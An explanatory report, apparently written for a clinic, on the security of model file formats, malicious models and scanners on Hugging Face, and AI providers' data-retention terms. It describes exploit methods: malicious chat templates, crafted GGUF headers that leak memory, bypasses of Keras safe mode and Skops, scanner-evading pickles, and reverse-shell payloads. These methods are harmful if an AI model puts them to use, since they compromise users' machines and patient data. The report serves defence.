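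Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings within about a month. It also fixed the tenth, which concerned empty tensors, but reversed that change because it broke compatibility with other libraries. The audit was short, but two consultants could check the library quite thoroughly in a week because it is small. By Hugging Face's count, it has about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older format that Keras used. EleutherAI acknowledges that nobody can prove the absence of flaws.

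Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face's hub. It joined the PyTorch Foundation on 8 April 2026, according to Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the code repository, while Hugging Face's two maintainers still run the project day to day. Existing files work as before. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the maintainers are also working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch itself can save models in safetensors. That could matter more than the change of ownership, since PyTorch's use of pickle is a major reason pickle models are still so common.

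### GGUF and its chat templates

If the clinic's server is short of memory, it will probably run a quantized model in GGUF. A GGUF file starts with metadata, including the name of the model's design, the tokenizer and usually a chat template, followed by a list of tensors and their numbers. The code for the design is in the program that runs the model, such as llama.cpp. Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operations in either GGUF or safetensors.

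The chat template needs care, though, because it is a small program. Publishers write it in Jinja, a language for filling in text that can repeat steps and choose between them, and the software runs it to prepare each conversation. In 2024 the developers of llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, fixed a flaw (CVE-2024-34359) that allowed a template in a GGUF file to run commands on the user's computer. They now run templates in a sandbox, which blocks access to Python's internals. Somebody at the clinic should still read the template, because a sandbox doesn't stop it from adding an instruction to the conversation. Templates for safetensors models, which are usually in a separate text file, need the same check.

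Attackers can also exploit mistakes in the software that reads GGUF files. Checkmarx's *CVE-2026-7482* describes one in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. An attacker sends Ollama a GGUF file that declares a tensor larger than the file. If the header declares 1,000 bytes but the file contains only 100, Ollama reads the missing 900 from whatever comes next in the computer's memory when it quantizes the model. Those bytes may include access keys or other users' conversations. Ollama writes them into the new model, which the attacker can then tell it to upload to a server they control.

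The attacker could obtain pieces of patient notes without running any code on the server. The flaw affects versions up to 0.17.0. To exploit it, an attacker must be able to send requests to the server, so the clinic should restrict who can reach it. The safetensors auditors found a similar missing check in 2023, but in that case the program would have stopped with an error instead of continuing to read.

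llama.cpp has had trouble of its own. oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026), which someone posted to a security mailing list in May, describes several flaws in its GGUF readers. One is a missing upper limit on alignment, the setting that determines how tensors line up in the file. The person who reported the flaws rated the worst of them critical, saying that a crafted file could make the program read outside the intended data. Others could exhaust the computer's memory.

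### ONNX

ONNX limits models to standard operations, such as multiplying two tensors, so a file can describe a model's design without any Python code. The software that runs the model already contains the code for each operation. Digregorio and colleagues note that scikit-learn's documentation calls ONNX the "most secure solution" for saving its models.

An external library of extra operations is ordinary code, so the user has to trust whoever wrote it. As with SavedModel, Kellas and colleagues consider abuse possible in certain settings but know of no real attack. File size is a more practical problem for the clinic. A single ONNX file can't exceed 2 gigabytes, so a large language model needs additional files for its weights.

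### PyTorch's restricted reader

Some models are available only as pickles. PyTorch can load these with a restricted reader, which a program turns on by setting `weights_only=True`. According to PyTorch's documentation, the reader runs only the functions needed to rebuild plain tensors and a few simple types, and it can't import anything while loading.

According to comments in PyTorch's source code, the reader checks each name in the file against a short built-in list. The list contains PyTorch's tensor types, the functions that rebuild them and a couple of standard Python containers. The 29-byte pickle that prints "Hello" would fail at its first instruction, because print isn't on the list. Users can add classes they consider safe.

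PyTorch introduced the weights_only setting in version 1.13 and turned it on by default in version 2.6. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* records a flaw in version 2.5.1 and earlier that let a malicious file run commands even with weights_only=True. The researcher who reported the flaw pointed out that PyTorch's documentation had treated the setting as safe, according to OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

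OSV's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes another bypass, in which a crafted file could corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0. In July, *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reported a further bypass, which works if the attacker has replaced a module in the user's Python environment that the reader trusts.

The restricted reader is still much better than the ordinary one. Its main drawback is that it also rejects harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories whose only models were pickles, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model that the reader would reject. These repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

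Some libraries turn the protection off. The text-analysis library flair does so because its models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's list. Anyone who loads a flair model with the library's normal command therefore gets the unrestricted reader, even on the latest version of PyTorch, and may never see the setting.

### How researchers got past Keras's safe mode

Keras's safe mode attempts the harder task of loading a complete model, including its design, without running hidden code. Skops, a library that Hugging Face introduced in 2022, attempts the same for scikit-learn models. Digregorio and colleagues studied the source code of both and found three previously unknown vulnerabilities in each. All six let an attacker run code while a user loaded a model.

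The first was the Keras attack that listed a Python function as a layer. Keras 3.9 stopped it by limiting models to trusted modules. The second got around that limit by using Keras's own functions. A Lambda layer can name an existing function instead of containing code. The researchers built a model that called one internal Keras function to turn off safe mode and another to load a second model without protection. The Keras team responded by limiting what a model can fetch from a trusted module and banning several internal functions.

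The third attack was simpler. Keras still opens models in the older HDF5 format, but it ignored safe_mode=True for these models without warning. An attacker could put malicious code in an ordinary Lambda layer and save the model in the old format, and the code would run when someone loaded the model.

Google's security team declined to fix this flaw. It told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", meaning a barrier people can rely on to stop an attacker. It also said that it didn't speak for the Keras team, which fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3.

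Skops leaves more of the checking to the user. It lists any types in a file that aren't trusted by default, and the user has to approve them before the model loads. In two of the attacks, the user approved one thing and Skops ran another. For example, Skops could show the user a harmless-looking name from one field of the file while a different field determined which function ran. In the third, if the model wasn't a ZIP archive, the Skops tool for writing model cards switched to a pickle-based reader without telling the user. Versions 0.12.0 and 0.13.0 fixed these flaws.

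Before this study, the official catalogue of vulnerabilities had no entries for safe mode or the current Keras format and only one for Skops, apparently because few people had looked. Fixes also take time to reach users. After Keras 3.9 came out, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases.

### What practitioners believe about "safe" settings

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning, recruited through social media and direct contacts. They didn't reveal that the study was about security, so that participants would raise the subject only if they were already thinking about it. The results cover only the 53 of 62 participants who had loaded or shared models. Nine of these 53 specialised in cybersecurity.

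The participants saw four short programs that loaded a shared model, two in Keras and two in PyTorch. Each pair differed in its security setting. Participants rated how comfortable they would be running each program, from 1 to 10, and explained any discomfort.

| Setting | Average comfort | Worried about hidden code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe_mode=False | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe_mode=True | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
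| PyTorch, weights_only=False | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights_only=True | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Both increases in comfort were statistically significant, and some increase is reasonable because both settings block simple attacks. But four of the eight people who still worried about Keras in safe mode were cybersecurity specialists, so 40 of the 44 other participants were not worried about it.

The names of the settings may have influenced people more than the risks did. With the protection off, a model can run any code in either framework, yet 44 people worried about this in Keras and only 28 in PyTorch. Keras's "safe_mode=False" sounds like a warning, unlike PyTorch's "weights_only=False". The PyTorch comparison is harder to interpret, though, because the researchers told participants that the restricted setting would require them to get the model's code separately, which some may have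 seen as another risk.

Of the 53, 39 said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub with security scanners. The sample was small and not random, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession. The change for safe mode was too large for chance to explain well.

### A separate list for each library

PyTorch's restricted reader rejects flair's models because it uses the same allowlist for every model. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a tool that works out a separate allowlist for each library from that library's source code.

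Suppose MedLab's models use a library that defines a class called Summariser, and each Summariser object contains a tokenizer and some layers. PickleBall starts with the definition of Summariser and finds the classes of its parts, then the classes of their parts, and so on. It also records any functions the library uses to rebuild these objects. It then produces a list of what a pickle may import and a shorter list of what it may call. Python's function for running operating-system commands isn't on either list, because nothing in a Summariser needs it.

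If a pickle refers to something that isn't on the list, PickleBall puts an inert placeholder in the model and raises an error only if something tries to use it. This lets the clinic load a harmless model that contains something unlisted, such as a leftover training record that isn't needed for summaries.

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models (79.8%), while PyTorch's restricted reader loaded 157 (62.3%). Both blocked all 84 malicious models. For the flair library, PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 models and the restricted reader loaded none. Most of PickleBall's failures involved two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, whose files refer to the same code by inconsistent names. Preparing a library's lists took a median of 14 seconds, and using them slowed loading by a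 median of less than 2%.

PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the tool would stop attackers who know how it works. Of the 84 models, 82 came from earlier studies of Hugging Face, so their creators weren't trying to get past it. PickleBall's lists are also longer than necessary. The list for Flair allows calls to 62 functions, though the models tested used only six. An attacker might find a harmful way to combine permitted functions, as Digregorio and colleagues did in their second attack on Keras. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack on pickles but don't rule one out.

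PickleBall also relies on the library being trustworthy, and some libraries needed small manual changes before the tool could analyse them. For now, it is most useful to people who need a particular pickle model and can't get it in another format.

### Choosing a format

If MedLab offers safetensors files and Transformers already includes the model's design, the clinic should load those files with Transformers and leave trust_remote_code off. GGUF is a reasonable alternative if the clinic keeps its software up to date and reads the chat template. The table below omits harmful weights and bugs in the loading software because those risks apply to every row.

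| Format or setting | What it blocks | What it leaves open | What the user must still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | All code in the weights file | Python files and pickles in the same repository | The model's code, configuration and tokenizer |
| GGUF | Python code and function calls in the model data | A malicious chat template | A program that supports the design, such as llama.cpp |
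| ONNX | Operations outside the standard set | External libraries of extra operations | Software that runs ONNX and, for a language model, a tokenizer |
| PyTorch, weights_only=True | Functions that aren't on PyTorch's list | Libraries that turn the setting off, and classes the user wrongly approves | The model's code |
| PyTorch, weights_only=False | Nothing | Any code in the file | The code for any custom parts |
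| Keras, safe_mode=True | Code in Lambda layers, and functions from untrusted modules | New ways to misuse Keras's own functions | Usually nothing, except the code for custom layers |
| Skops | Types that the user hasn't approved | Approval of a dangerous type by mistake | A decision on each unfamiliar type |
| PickleBall | Functions that the library doesn't need | Harmful combinations of permitted functions | A trustworthy library to analyse |

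## How common are malicious model files, and do scanners catch them?

Suppose MedLab offers its summariser only as a pickle file. Before loading it, clinic staff will want to know how often such files are malicious and how much to rely on the "safe" or "unsafe" label that Hugging Face shows beside the file.

Published counts of malicious or suspect models on Hugging Face differ more than 500-fold. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) used a tool called MalHug to find 91 malicious models. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported around 100 the same year. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. JFrog and Protect AI both sell scanning software.

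The newest figures leave it unclear how common malicious model files are. JFrog raised its count to 495 in its *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026). Qin, Li and colleagues manually inspected 706 pickle files from popular repositories in *DITTO* (2026) and found none that were malicious.

### Why the counts differ

| Result | What the researchers examined | What they counted |
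|---|---|---|
| 91 models (2024) | All 705,991 models that anyone could download in July 2024 | Models with malicious code, including some researchers' tests |
| About 100 models (2024) | New uploads, several times a day | Models with "real, harmful payloads" |
| 51,700 models (2025) | 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories | Models with anything that could run code, whatever its purpose |
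| 495 models (2026) | Models on Hugging Face | Models with live payloads, such as reverse shells |
| 0 files (2026) | 706 pickle files from repositories with over 1,000 downloads a month | Malicious behaviour during loading |

Zhao and colleagues ran MalHug for three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug turns the instructions in a model file into readable code without running them, then traces where data would go. For example, it would flag code that reads a computer's details and sends them to another machine. The researchers reviewed the results by hand and found 91 malicious models, of which 76 used pickle or a closely related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers.

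That is about one model in 7,800. The 91 were uploaded between March 2022 and June 2024, so they weren't three months' worth of new attacks. Some were researchers' experiments that did no direct harm. JFrog likewise wrote that most "malicious" payloads on the hub came from researchers and bug-bounty hunters, who earn money by reporting flaws. One such file opened the calculator on a Mac as proof that it could run a command. The number of real attacks in 2024 was therefore probably well below 100.

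Protect AI's much larger figure of 51,700 models, about 3.7% of the repositories scanned, counts models that call for caution, whether or not they are malicious. Its scanner, Guardian, treats any ability to run code as unsafe because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. In an earlier count, Protect AI found 3,354 models that could run arbitrary code among more than 400,000, or less than 1%. Guardian now recognises more formats and more kinds of problem than it did then, so the increase doesn't show that attacks became more common.

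The same goes for JFrog's rise from 100 to 495. Hugging Face gained 1.4 million models in 2025, and JFrog introduced a new scanning method between the two counts. JFrog's live payloads also include "system command execution", a broad category that covers even opening a calculator.

Qin and colleagues found no malicious files, which is reassuring about popular models. However, they inspected by hand only the files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" or had not successfully scanned, leaving out thousands of others. All these counts also omit any malicious files that the researchers failed to recognise.

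Confirmed malicious models are rare, perhaps one in several thousand. That average may not reflect the clinic's risk well, because attackers will try to steer people towards the bad model, as happened with the fake Privacy Filter.

### What malicious files have done

In 2024 a new user called baller423 uploaded a PyTorch model named goober2. When someone loaded it, hidden code checked the computer's operating system and opened a reverse shell to an outside address. JFrog traced the address to a South Korean research network, which suggests that the uploader may have been a researcher. JFrog then connected to the address from a decoy computer stocked with fake secrets, but the connection ended after a day without receiving any commands.

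An account called star23 uploaded similar models. The page for one had a warning not to download it. Users reported a dangerous payload in another, and Hugging Face blocked that model. Zhao and colleagues found ten malicious models from this account, with reverse shells that connected to addresses in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland. Even if the uploader meant them as research, loading one could give a stranger control of the user's computer.

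In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two more pickle models that opened reverse shells. It named the malware nullifAI, as heise online reported.

Attackers also put malware in dataset-loading scripts on the hub, and Zhao and colleagues found nine such scripts. One was plainly meant to steal data rather than demonstrate an attack, since it closed the Chrome browser, copied the user's saved passwords and cookies, and sent them to a remote server.

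A campaign reported in 2026 used Hugging Face datasets to store Android malware. According to TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign*, the malware could record a phone's screen, capture the lock-screen password and imitate the login pages of payment apps. After one repository disappeared in late December 2025, another with the same underlying code appeared almost immediately. Hugging Face removed the datasets when a security firm reported them. Better checks on model files would not have helped, because the attack did not require victims to load a model.

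### How scanners work

Most model scanners read a pickle's instructions without running them. They find the functions named in the file and compare them with predefined lists. In the 29-byte pickle that prints "Hello", a scanner would find one function, print.

ModelScan, a free tool from Protect AI, mainly uses a list of forbidden functions. Fickling, from Trail of Bits, uses a list of permitted ones, and Picklescan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) explains why neither kind of list works well alone. Machine-learning libraries keep adding functions, so a scanner with a permitted list flags many harmless models, while a forbidden list misses any dangerous function that isn't on it. Picklescan leaves functions on neither list for the user to judge, and many users don't know enough about security to do so.

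Even a complete list wouldn't be enough, because some functions are harmless or dangerous depending on how a file uses them. Python's getattr fetches part of an object by name. YOLO models use it to fetch the function that processes an image, but an attacker could use it to fetch the function that runs operating-system commands. MalHug's first filter found getattr 3,775 times in model files, and Zhao and colleagues identified none of those uses as malicious.

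Some newer scanners therefore look at how a file uses each function. JFrog's scanner extracts the hidden code and analyses it. Qin and colleagues built a scanner, also called DITTO, that follows a pickle's instructions without running the risky ones, then asks a language model whether they look like normal loading.

Another approach is to load the file in isolation and watch what happens. A research tool called ModelTracer records the operating system requests made during loading and looks for suspicious ones, such as starting another program. According to Pradhan and colleagues, it found 14 malicious models among 12,793, but its creators have not released those models for others to check. This method takes more computing power than reading the file, and it can miss code that stays inactive during the test.

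General antivirus programs mostly target threats other than malicious model files. ClamAV, which Hugging Face runs on every uploaded file, recognises ordinary malware but isn't designed to detect attacks on machine-learning frameworks. VirusTotal checks files with 77 antivirus engines, but only one of them flagged a published attack on model scanners.

### What Hugging Face's labels mean

Hugging Face says it runs ClamAV and Picklescan and also shows results from JFrog and from Protect AI's Guardian, which checks files in public repositories. Pradhan and colleagues also list VirusTotal. Each scanner gives its own result. Digregorio and colleagues found that the final label is the most severe of these, so one "unsafe" result makes the label "unsafe" even if all the others are clean.

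An "unsafe" label warns users but usually doesn't stop them from downloading the file. JFrog noted this in 2024, and it still appears to be true. Qin and colleagues found 21 pickle files labeled "unsafe" in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. One of the affected repositories had about 600,000 downloads a month.

Of the 8,859 pickle files with a scan result, 5,840 had the label "safe" and 2,998, about a third, had "caution". The remaining 21 files were all harmless, and most were YOLO models that used getattr in the ordinary way.

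JFrog (2025) had already reported that more than 96% of the models that pickle scanning marked "unsafe" were false alarms. JFrog was launching its own scanner on the hub, which gave it a commercial reason to criticise others, but the 21 harmless files also suggest that false alarms are common. JFrog also counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. People who see that many warnings on good models may stop reading the warnings.

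### False alarms and missed files

Qin and colleagues tested four scanners on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones. The last two columns of the table cover only the files each scanner successfully analysed.

| Scanner | Files it could analyse | Harmless files it flagged | Malicious files it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Picklescan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
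| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

Picklescan's 0% excludes at least seven malicious files that the scanner couldn't analyse, so the figure overstates its performance. Fickling flagged nearly everything, so its warnings barely help users distinguish malicious files from safe ones.

DITTO did best, but its creators also assembled the test, which included the attacks they had designed it to catch. Its results also depend on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, all of them demonstrations that ran a command without doing real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. Its standard version took about four seconds per file, compared with roughly a fifth of a second for the other scanners.

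Even a scanner this accurate would mostly give false alarms on a real hub. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, about 21 in every 100,000 models in pickle formats are malicious. If a scanner caught all 21 and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the rest, it would produce about 700 false alarms, and 97% of its warnings would be wrong. At Picklescan's false-alarm rate, there would be about 28,700. Because malicious files are so rare, JFrog's 96% doesn't prove that a scanner is bad.

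Digregorio and colleagues tested the scanners on Hugging Face. With the company's permission, they uploaded files that exploited the flaws they had found in Keras and Skops, along with simpler files for comparison. The malicious files only opened a command shell. The flaws had been public for several weeks by then, and the researchers did not disguise the files.

| Files uploaded | Final label "unsafe" | Final label "safe" | No final label |
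|---|---|---|---|
| 7 malicious | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 harmless, with a Lambda layer | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 harmless, without one | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The two malicious files labelled "safe" were Skops models. None of the scanners supported Skops, even though Hugging Face had introduced the format. Guardian reported "No issue" and JFrog's scanner reported "not a model", and Hugging Face combined these into "Safe". A label such as "not checked" would have been accurate. Eleven files are too few to calculate an error rate, but they show that a file can get a "safe" label when no scanner supports its format.

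Researchers have also built files to get past scanners. In Liu and colleagues' 2025 test of four scanners, every scanner missed some of these files, and the best one missed 89% of one set. Every scanner also missed some in Pradhan and colleagues' 2026 test of ten scanners.

### What a "safe" label is worth

Despite those results, scanning is useful because it makes simple malware harder to spread through a hub, and many attackers put in less effort than these researchers. The malicious files in public collections are often crude. Apart from getattr, the functions that MalHug's filter found most often in pickle models were exec, eval and the command for running system programs, which any reasonable forbidden list includes. In Qin and colleagues' test, Picklescan flagged every malicious file it could analyse, and the check takes a fraction of a second.

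This defence of scanning has two weaknesses. The collections contain only files that somebody detected, so they can't show how many sophisticated malicious files remain undetected on the hub. A scan also protects people only if someone acts on the result. Hugging Face usually leaves flagged files available, so the clinic would have to block them itself or use a download service that does.

For MedLab's pickle, a "safe" label would mean that Hugging Face's scanners had reported no danger in that file. That would make a crude attack less likely, but it wouldn't show whether every scanner could read the file or whether the model leaves out penicillin allergies.

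An "unsafe" label would more likely be a false alarm than an attack, but the clinic can't easily tell which. The consultant should not use the file and should ask MedLab for a safetensors version. Even with a "safe" label, safetensors would be the better choice, and a pickle file would still need to be opened with the restricted reader on an isolated machine.

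## What do no-training and no-retention promises cover?

If the clinic calls a hosted model instead of loading MedLab's files, it sends every patient note to another company. "We don't use your data" could then mean any of four promises:

- No training: the provider won't use prompts and outputs to train models.
- Limited retention: the provider deletes prompts and outputs after a set time or, under zero data retention (ZDR), doesn't store them once it has answered.
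- No human review: the provider's staff won't read them.
- No sharing: the provider won't pass them to other companies, apart from suppliers that help run the service.

A provider can promise not to train on customers' data and still retain it or let employees read it. According to Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API*, Google doesn't use paying customers' prompts or responses to improve its products. But according to its *Abuse monitoring*, Google retains both for 55 days to look for misuse, and authorised employees may read whatever its filters flag.

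Google Cloud sells access to models from several developers, and its terms for logging and sharing data vary by model. It may log prompts and responses for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) for up to 30 days. If the customer has a Master Agreement, Google's staff have no right to read these logs, which sit in the customer's own part of the cloud. Google describes this as meeting zero data retention (ZDR) standards, so a service described this way may still keep logs for a month. To use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Google Cloud, customers must let Google share their prompts and responses with Anthropic. Google doesn't train on the logs in either case.

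### The wording of the training clause

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement lets the company use prompts and outputs only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. OpenAI may not use them "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. *No Use of Customer Content for Training*, a page on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, records the same rule in a later version of the agreement. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* had no exception for consent and didn't list abuse prevention as a permitted use.

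Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* state that "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." This is narrower than OpenAI's clause because it bars training but not other kinds of product improvement, such as studying prompts to decide which features to build. However, another clause makes customer content confidential, and Anthropic may use confidential information only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract, which rules out much of this other use.

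Google sells Gemini in two ways, each with its own terms. For the paid Gemini API, it promises not to use prompts to improve its products, which is about as broad as OpenAI's wording. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* rules out training and fine-tuning without the customer's "prior permission or instruction", which is closer to Anthropic's wording.

Google Cloud also hosts open-weight models, and its training restriction applies to every model it manages on the platform. By contrast, a July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, listed DeepSeek's own service as training on users' inputs by default. The terms for an open-weight model therefore depend on who runs it, so the clinic could get a no-training promise from one host but not from another for the same weights.

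Retention is less clear for hosted open-weight models. Google Cloud lists prompt logging for them as off by default. But OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, says Google may keep prompts sent to open-weight models on its Vertex platform to prevent abuse. A customer who needs certainty should ask Google for a written answer.

The business terms of all three companies make an exception if the customer consents, and consent can be as simple as changing a setting. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe a Development Partner Program. Once a customer turns it on, Anthropic may train on whatever that customer submits. The clinic should check that nobody has turned it on.

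### Which document decides

The training clause is one sentence in a stack of documents, and some of the others can override it.

| Document | What it decides | Can the provider change it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Order form signed by both sides | Price, length and any negotiated terms | No |
| Service-specific terms | Rules for particular products and models | Yes, with notice |
| Main agreement | Training, confidentiality and liability | Yes, with notice |
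| Data processing agreement (DPA) | How the provider handles personal data | Probably, where it is part of the main agreement |
| Subprocessor list | Which suppliers handle personal data | Yes, but the customer can object |
| ZDR addendum or approval | Which accounts get ZDR | Partly, by excluding particular models |
| Product documentation | Which features store data, and for how long | Yes, by editing a web page |

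When documents conflict, OpenAI's 2025 agreement gives priority to the order form, then the service-specific terms, then the agreement itself. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) still take priority over its main agreement, and Anthropic's Service Specific Terms take priority over Anthropic's. A lawyer who reads only the main agreement can therefore miss the rule that applies.

Anthropic has used this layer to change what ZDR covers. The current version of its Service Specific Terms adds a section F, which lets Anthropic designate "Covered Models", keep customers' prompts and outputs from those models, and review that data for safety. Section F expressly overrides any ZDR commitment. This allowed the 30-day retention rule that Anthropic announced in 2026 for its most capable models, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported.

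Anthropic can make such a change by posting it 30 days in advance, but the change can't apply retroactively. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also requires at least 30 days' notice of changes that OpenAI considers material, and it treats continued use as acceptance. Legally required changes can take effect sooner at both companies.

A signed order form gives more protection against later changes to the terms. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, most later updates don't apply to an order form that both sides have already signed. The exception is for features launched after the signing, where the new terms apply once the customer first uses the feature. Orders placed through an automated web page don't get this protection, and a small clinic would probably sign up that way.

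OpenAI's DPA covers only personal data, which it calls "Customer Data" (OpenAI, 2025). If the clinic strips a note of everything that could identify the patient, the DPA may no longer apply to it. The training clause still does, because it covers all inputs and outputs. Under the DPA, OpenAI must also treat the customer's account settings as instructions and follow them, but the clinic, as the customer, is responsible for choosing retention settings that comply with the law.

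A subprocessor is an outside company that handles personal data on the provider's behalf. OpenAI's customers approve the existing list in advance, and OpenAI tells them about additions, by email if they subscribe. Customers have 30 days to object. If the two sides can't agree on an alternative, either may end the affected service, but the clinic can't veto a supplier. OpenAI must impose comparable duties on its subprocessors and remains liable for what they do.

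Product documentation has legal weight. In its 2025 agreement, OpenAI warrants that the services will match the documentation in all material respects, but OpenAI writes the documentation and can revise it. ConductAtlas counted 23 changes to OpenAI's documents in one 30-day period, more than a clinic's manager is likely to read.

### How the terms vary by account

The clinic's greatest exposure may come from a doctor who pastes a note into a personal chatbot account, because consumer accounts have weaker terms. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Anthropic was the only one of seven companies that didn't train on users' inputs by default. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would start training on consumer chats if users allowed it and keep those chats for five years. Users who refused kept the existing 30-day retention period.

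The consumer terms that ConductAtlas reproduces allow Anthropic to train on chats unless the user opts out. After an opt-out, Anthropic may still train on chats that the user sends as feedback or that its systems flag for safety review. OpenAI's consumer terms from January 2026 also allow training unless the user opts out, according to ConductAtlas. Some consumer Gemini chats go to human reviewers, according to an automated assessment by Terms.Law (2026), a website about contract terms.

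Google makes a similar distinction within its API. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google uses free-tier prompts and responses to develop its products and machine-learning technology, and human reviewers may read them. It doesn't use paid-tier prompts and responses this way. In the 2024 version, a request counted as paid only if Google charged for it. Google later changed the rule so that once a customer activates a billing account, all of their use counts as paid for data purposes, including requests it doesn't charge for. People in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK get the paid tier's data rules on either tier.

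The clinic probably can't use either tier. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) prohibit use "in clinical practice", and a 2026 summary by ConductAtlas still lists medical uses among those Google forbids.

Business accounts have stronger terms, which vary by product. In ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI stores conversations and lets the customer's administrators control deletion, according to ConductAtlas' *Data Retention and Conversation Storage Practices*. The table shows the defaults for several kinds of access.

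| Access | Trains by default? | How long it keeps prompts and outputs | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer: Claude | Yes, unless the user opts out | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Training on feedback and flagged chats despite an opt-out |
| Free API: Gemini | Yes, outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | 55 days for abuse monitoring | Human reviewers may read prompts |
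| Paid API: Gemini | No | 55 days for abuse monitoring | 30 days for Google Search and Maps features, with no way to turn this off |
| Standard API: OpenAI | No | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; some features store data until the customer deletes it |
| Standard API: Anthropic | No | No fixed period in the Commercial Terms | Development Partner Program; Covered Models |
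| Enterprise: ChatGPT | No | As administrators choose | Legal duties |
| Enterprise with ZDR: Anthropic's Claude Code | No | Not stored after the response | Flagged sessions for up to two years |
| Cloud reseller: most Gemini models on Google Cloud | No | Only flagged prompts, for up to 90 days | Customers with a Master Agreement are exempt by default |
| Cloud reseller: OpenAI's flagship models on Google Cloud | No | Up to 30 days | No such logs if OpenAI approves ZDR for the project |
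| Cloud reseller: Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | No | Up to 30 days | Google shares the data with Anthropic |

A customer who moves from a developer's own API to a cloud company can lose protections without noticing. For example, ZDR approval for OpenAI's own API doesn't carry over to OpenAI's models on Google Cloud. The customer has to apply again through Google, and OpenAI decides whether to approve the application. Despite its name, the request setting `store: false` doesn't turn on ZDR for OpenAI models on Google Cloud.

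Using a model through a cloud company can also keep data from the model's developer. Amazon and Google host Claude on their own systems, and Anthropic states in its terms that it has no access to customers' prompts or outputs there, except under the Covered Models clause.

### What zero data retention leaves out

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes ZDR as a clear promise not to retain prompts or responses after processing a request. Most of the exceptions are in other documents:

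- Stored files: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep files that a customer uploads for repeated use. Anthropic keeps them until the customer deletes them, whatever its ZDR agreement provides. Google's also expire by themselves.
- Batch jobs: A customer can submit thousands of requests together and collect the answers later, so the provider has to store them in the meantime. OpenAI keeps batch data until the customer deletes it, and some of Anthropic's batch requests override ZDR too.
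- Caches: Providers save their processing of repeated text so that they don't have to redo it. OpenAI may keep this data in encrypted form for up to 24 hours. Google holds cached data in memory for the same time and doesn't count this as retention. For some models, Google Cloud also writes cached data to storage for up to 24 hours, unless the customer turns that off.
- Search and other tools: If a Gemini request uses Google Search, Google stores the prompt and the answer for 30 days under its developer API. Google Cloud stores search queries and context for up to three days. Neither lets customers turn this off. Outside tools that a model calls follow their own companies' policies.
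- Legal duties: US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans images and files for it, and keeps flagged images for staff to review even under ZDR.
- Misuse: Anthropic's ZDR arrangements allow it to store data where necessary to combat misuse. It also keeps the results of the automated checks it runs on each customer's use.
- Feedback: OpenAI may use a customer's feedback about its services without restriction, and Anthropic has a similar right. Google's *Data logging and sharing* invites paying customers to contribute their logs to improve its models, and warns them not to include confidential data. If a doctor reports a bad summary and pastes in the patient's note, it isn't obvious whether the feedback clause or the confidentiality clause governs the note.

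ZDR is also available only to customers the provider approves, and it covers only some of their activity. At Anthropic it normally applies to the API but not to Workbench, a web page where developers try out prompts. If the clinic's consultant tested the summariser in Workbench with a real note, ZDR would not cover the test. It also would not cover a Claude Code session if the consultant had signed in with a personal account.

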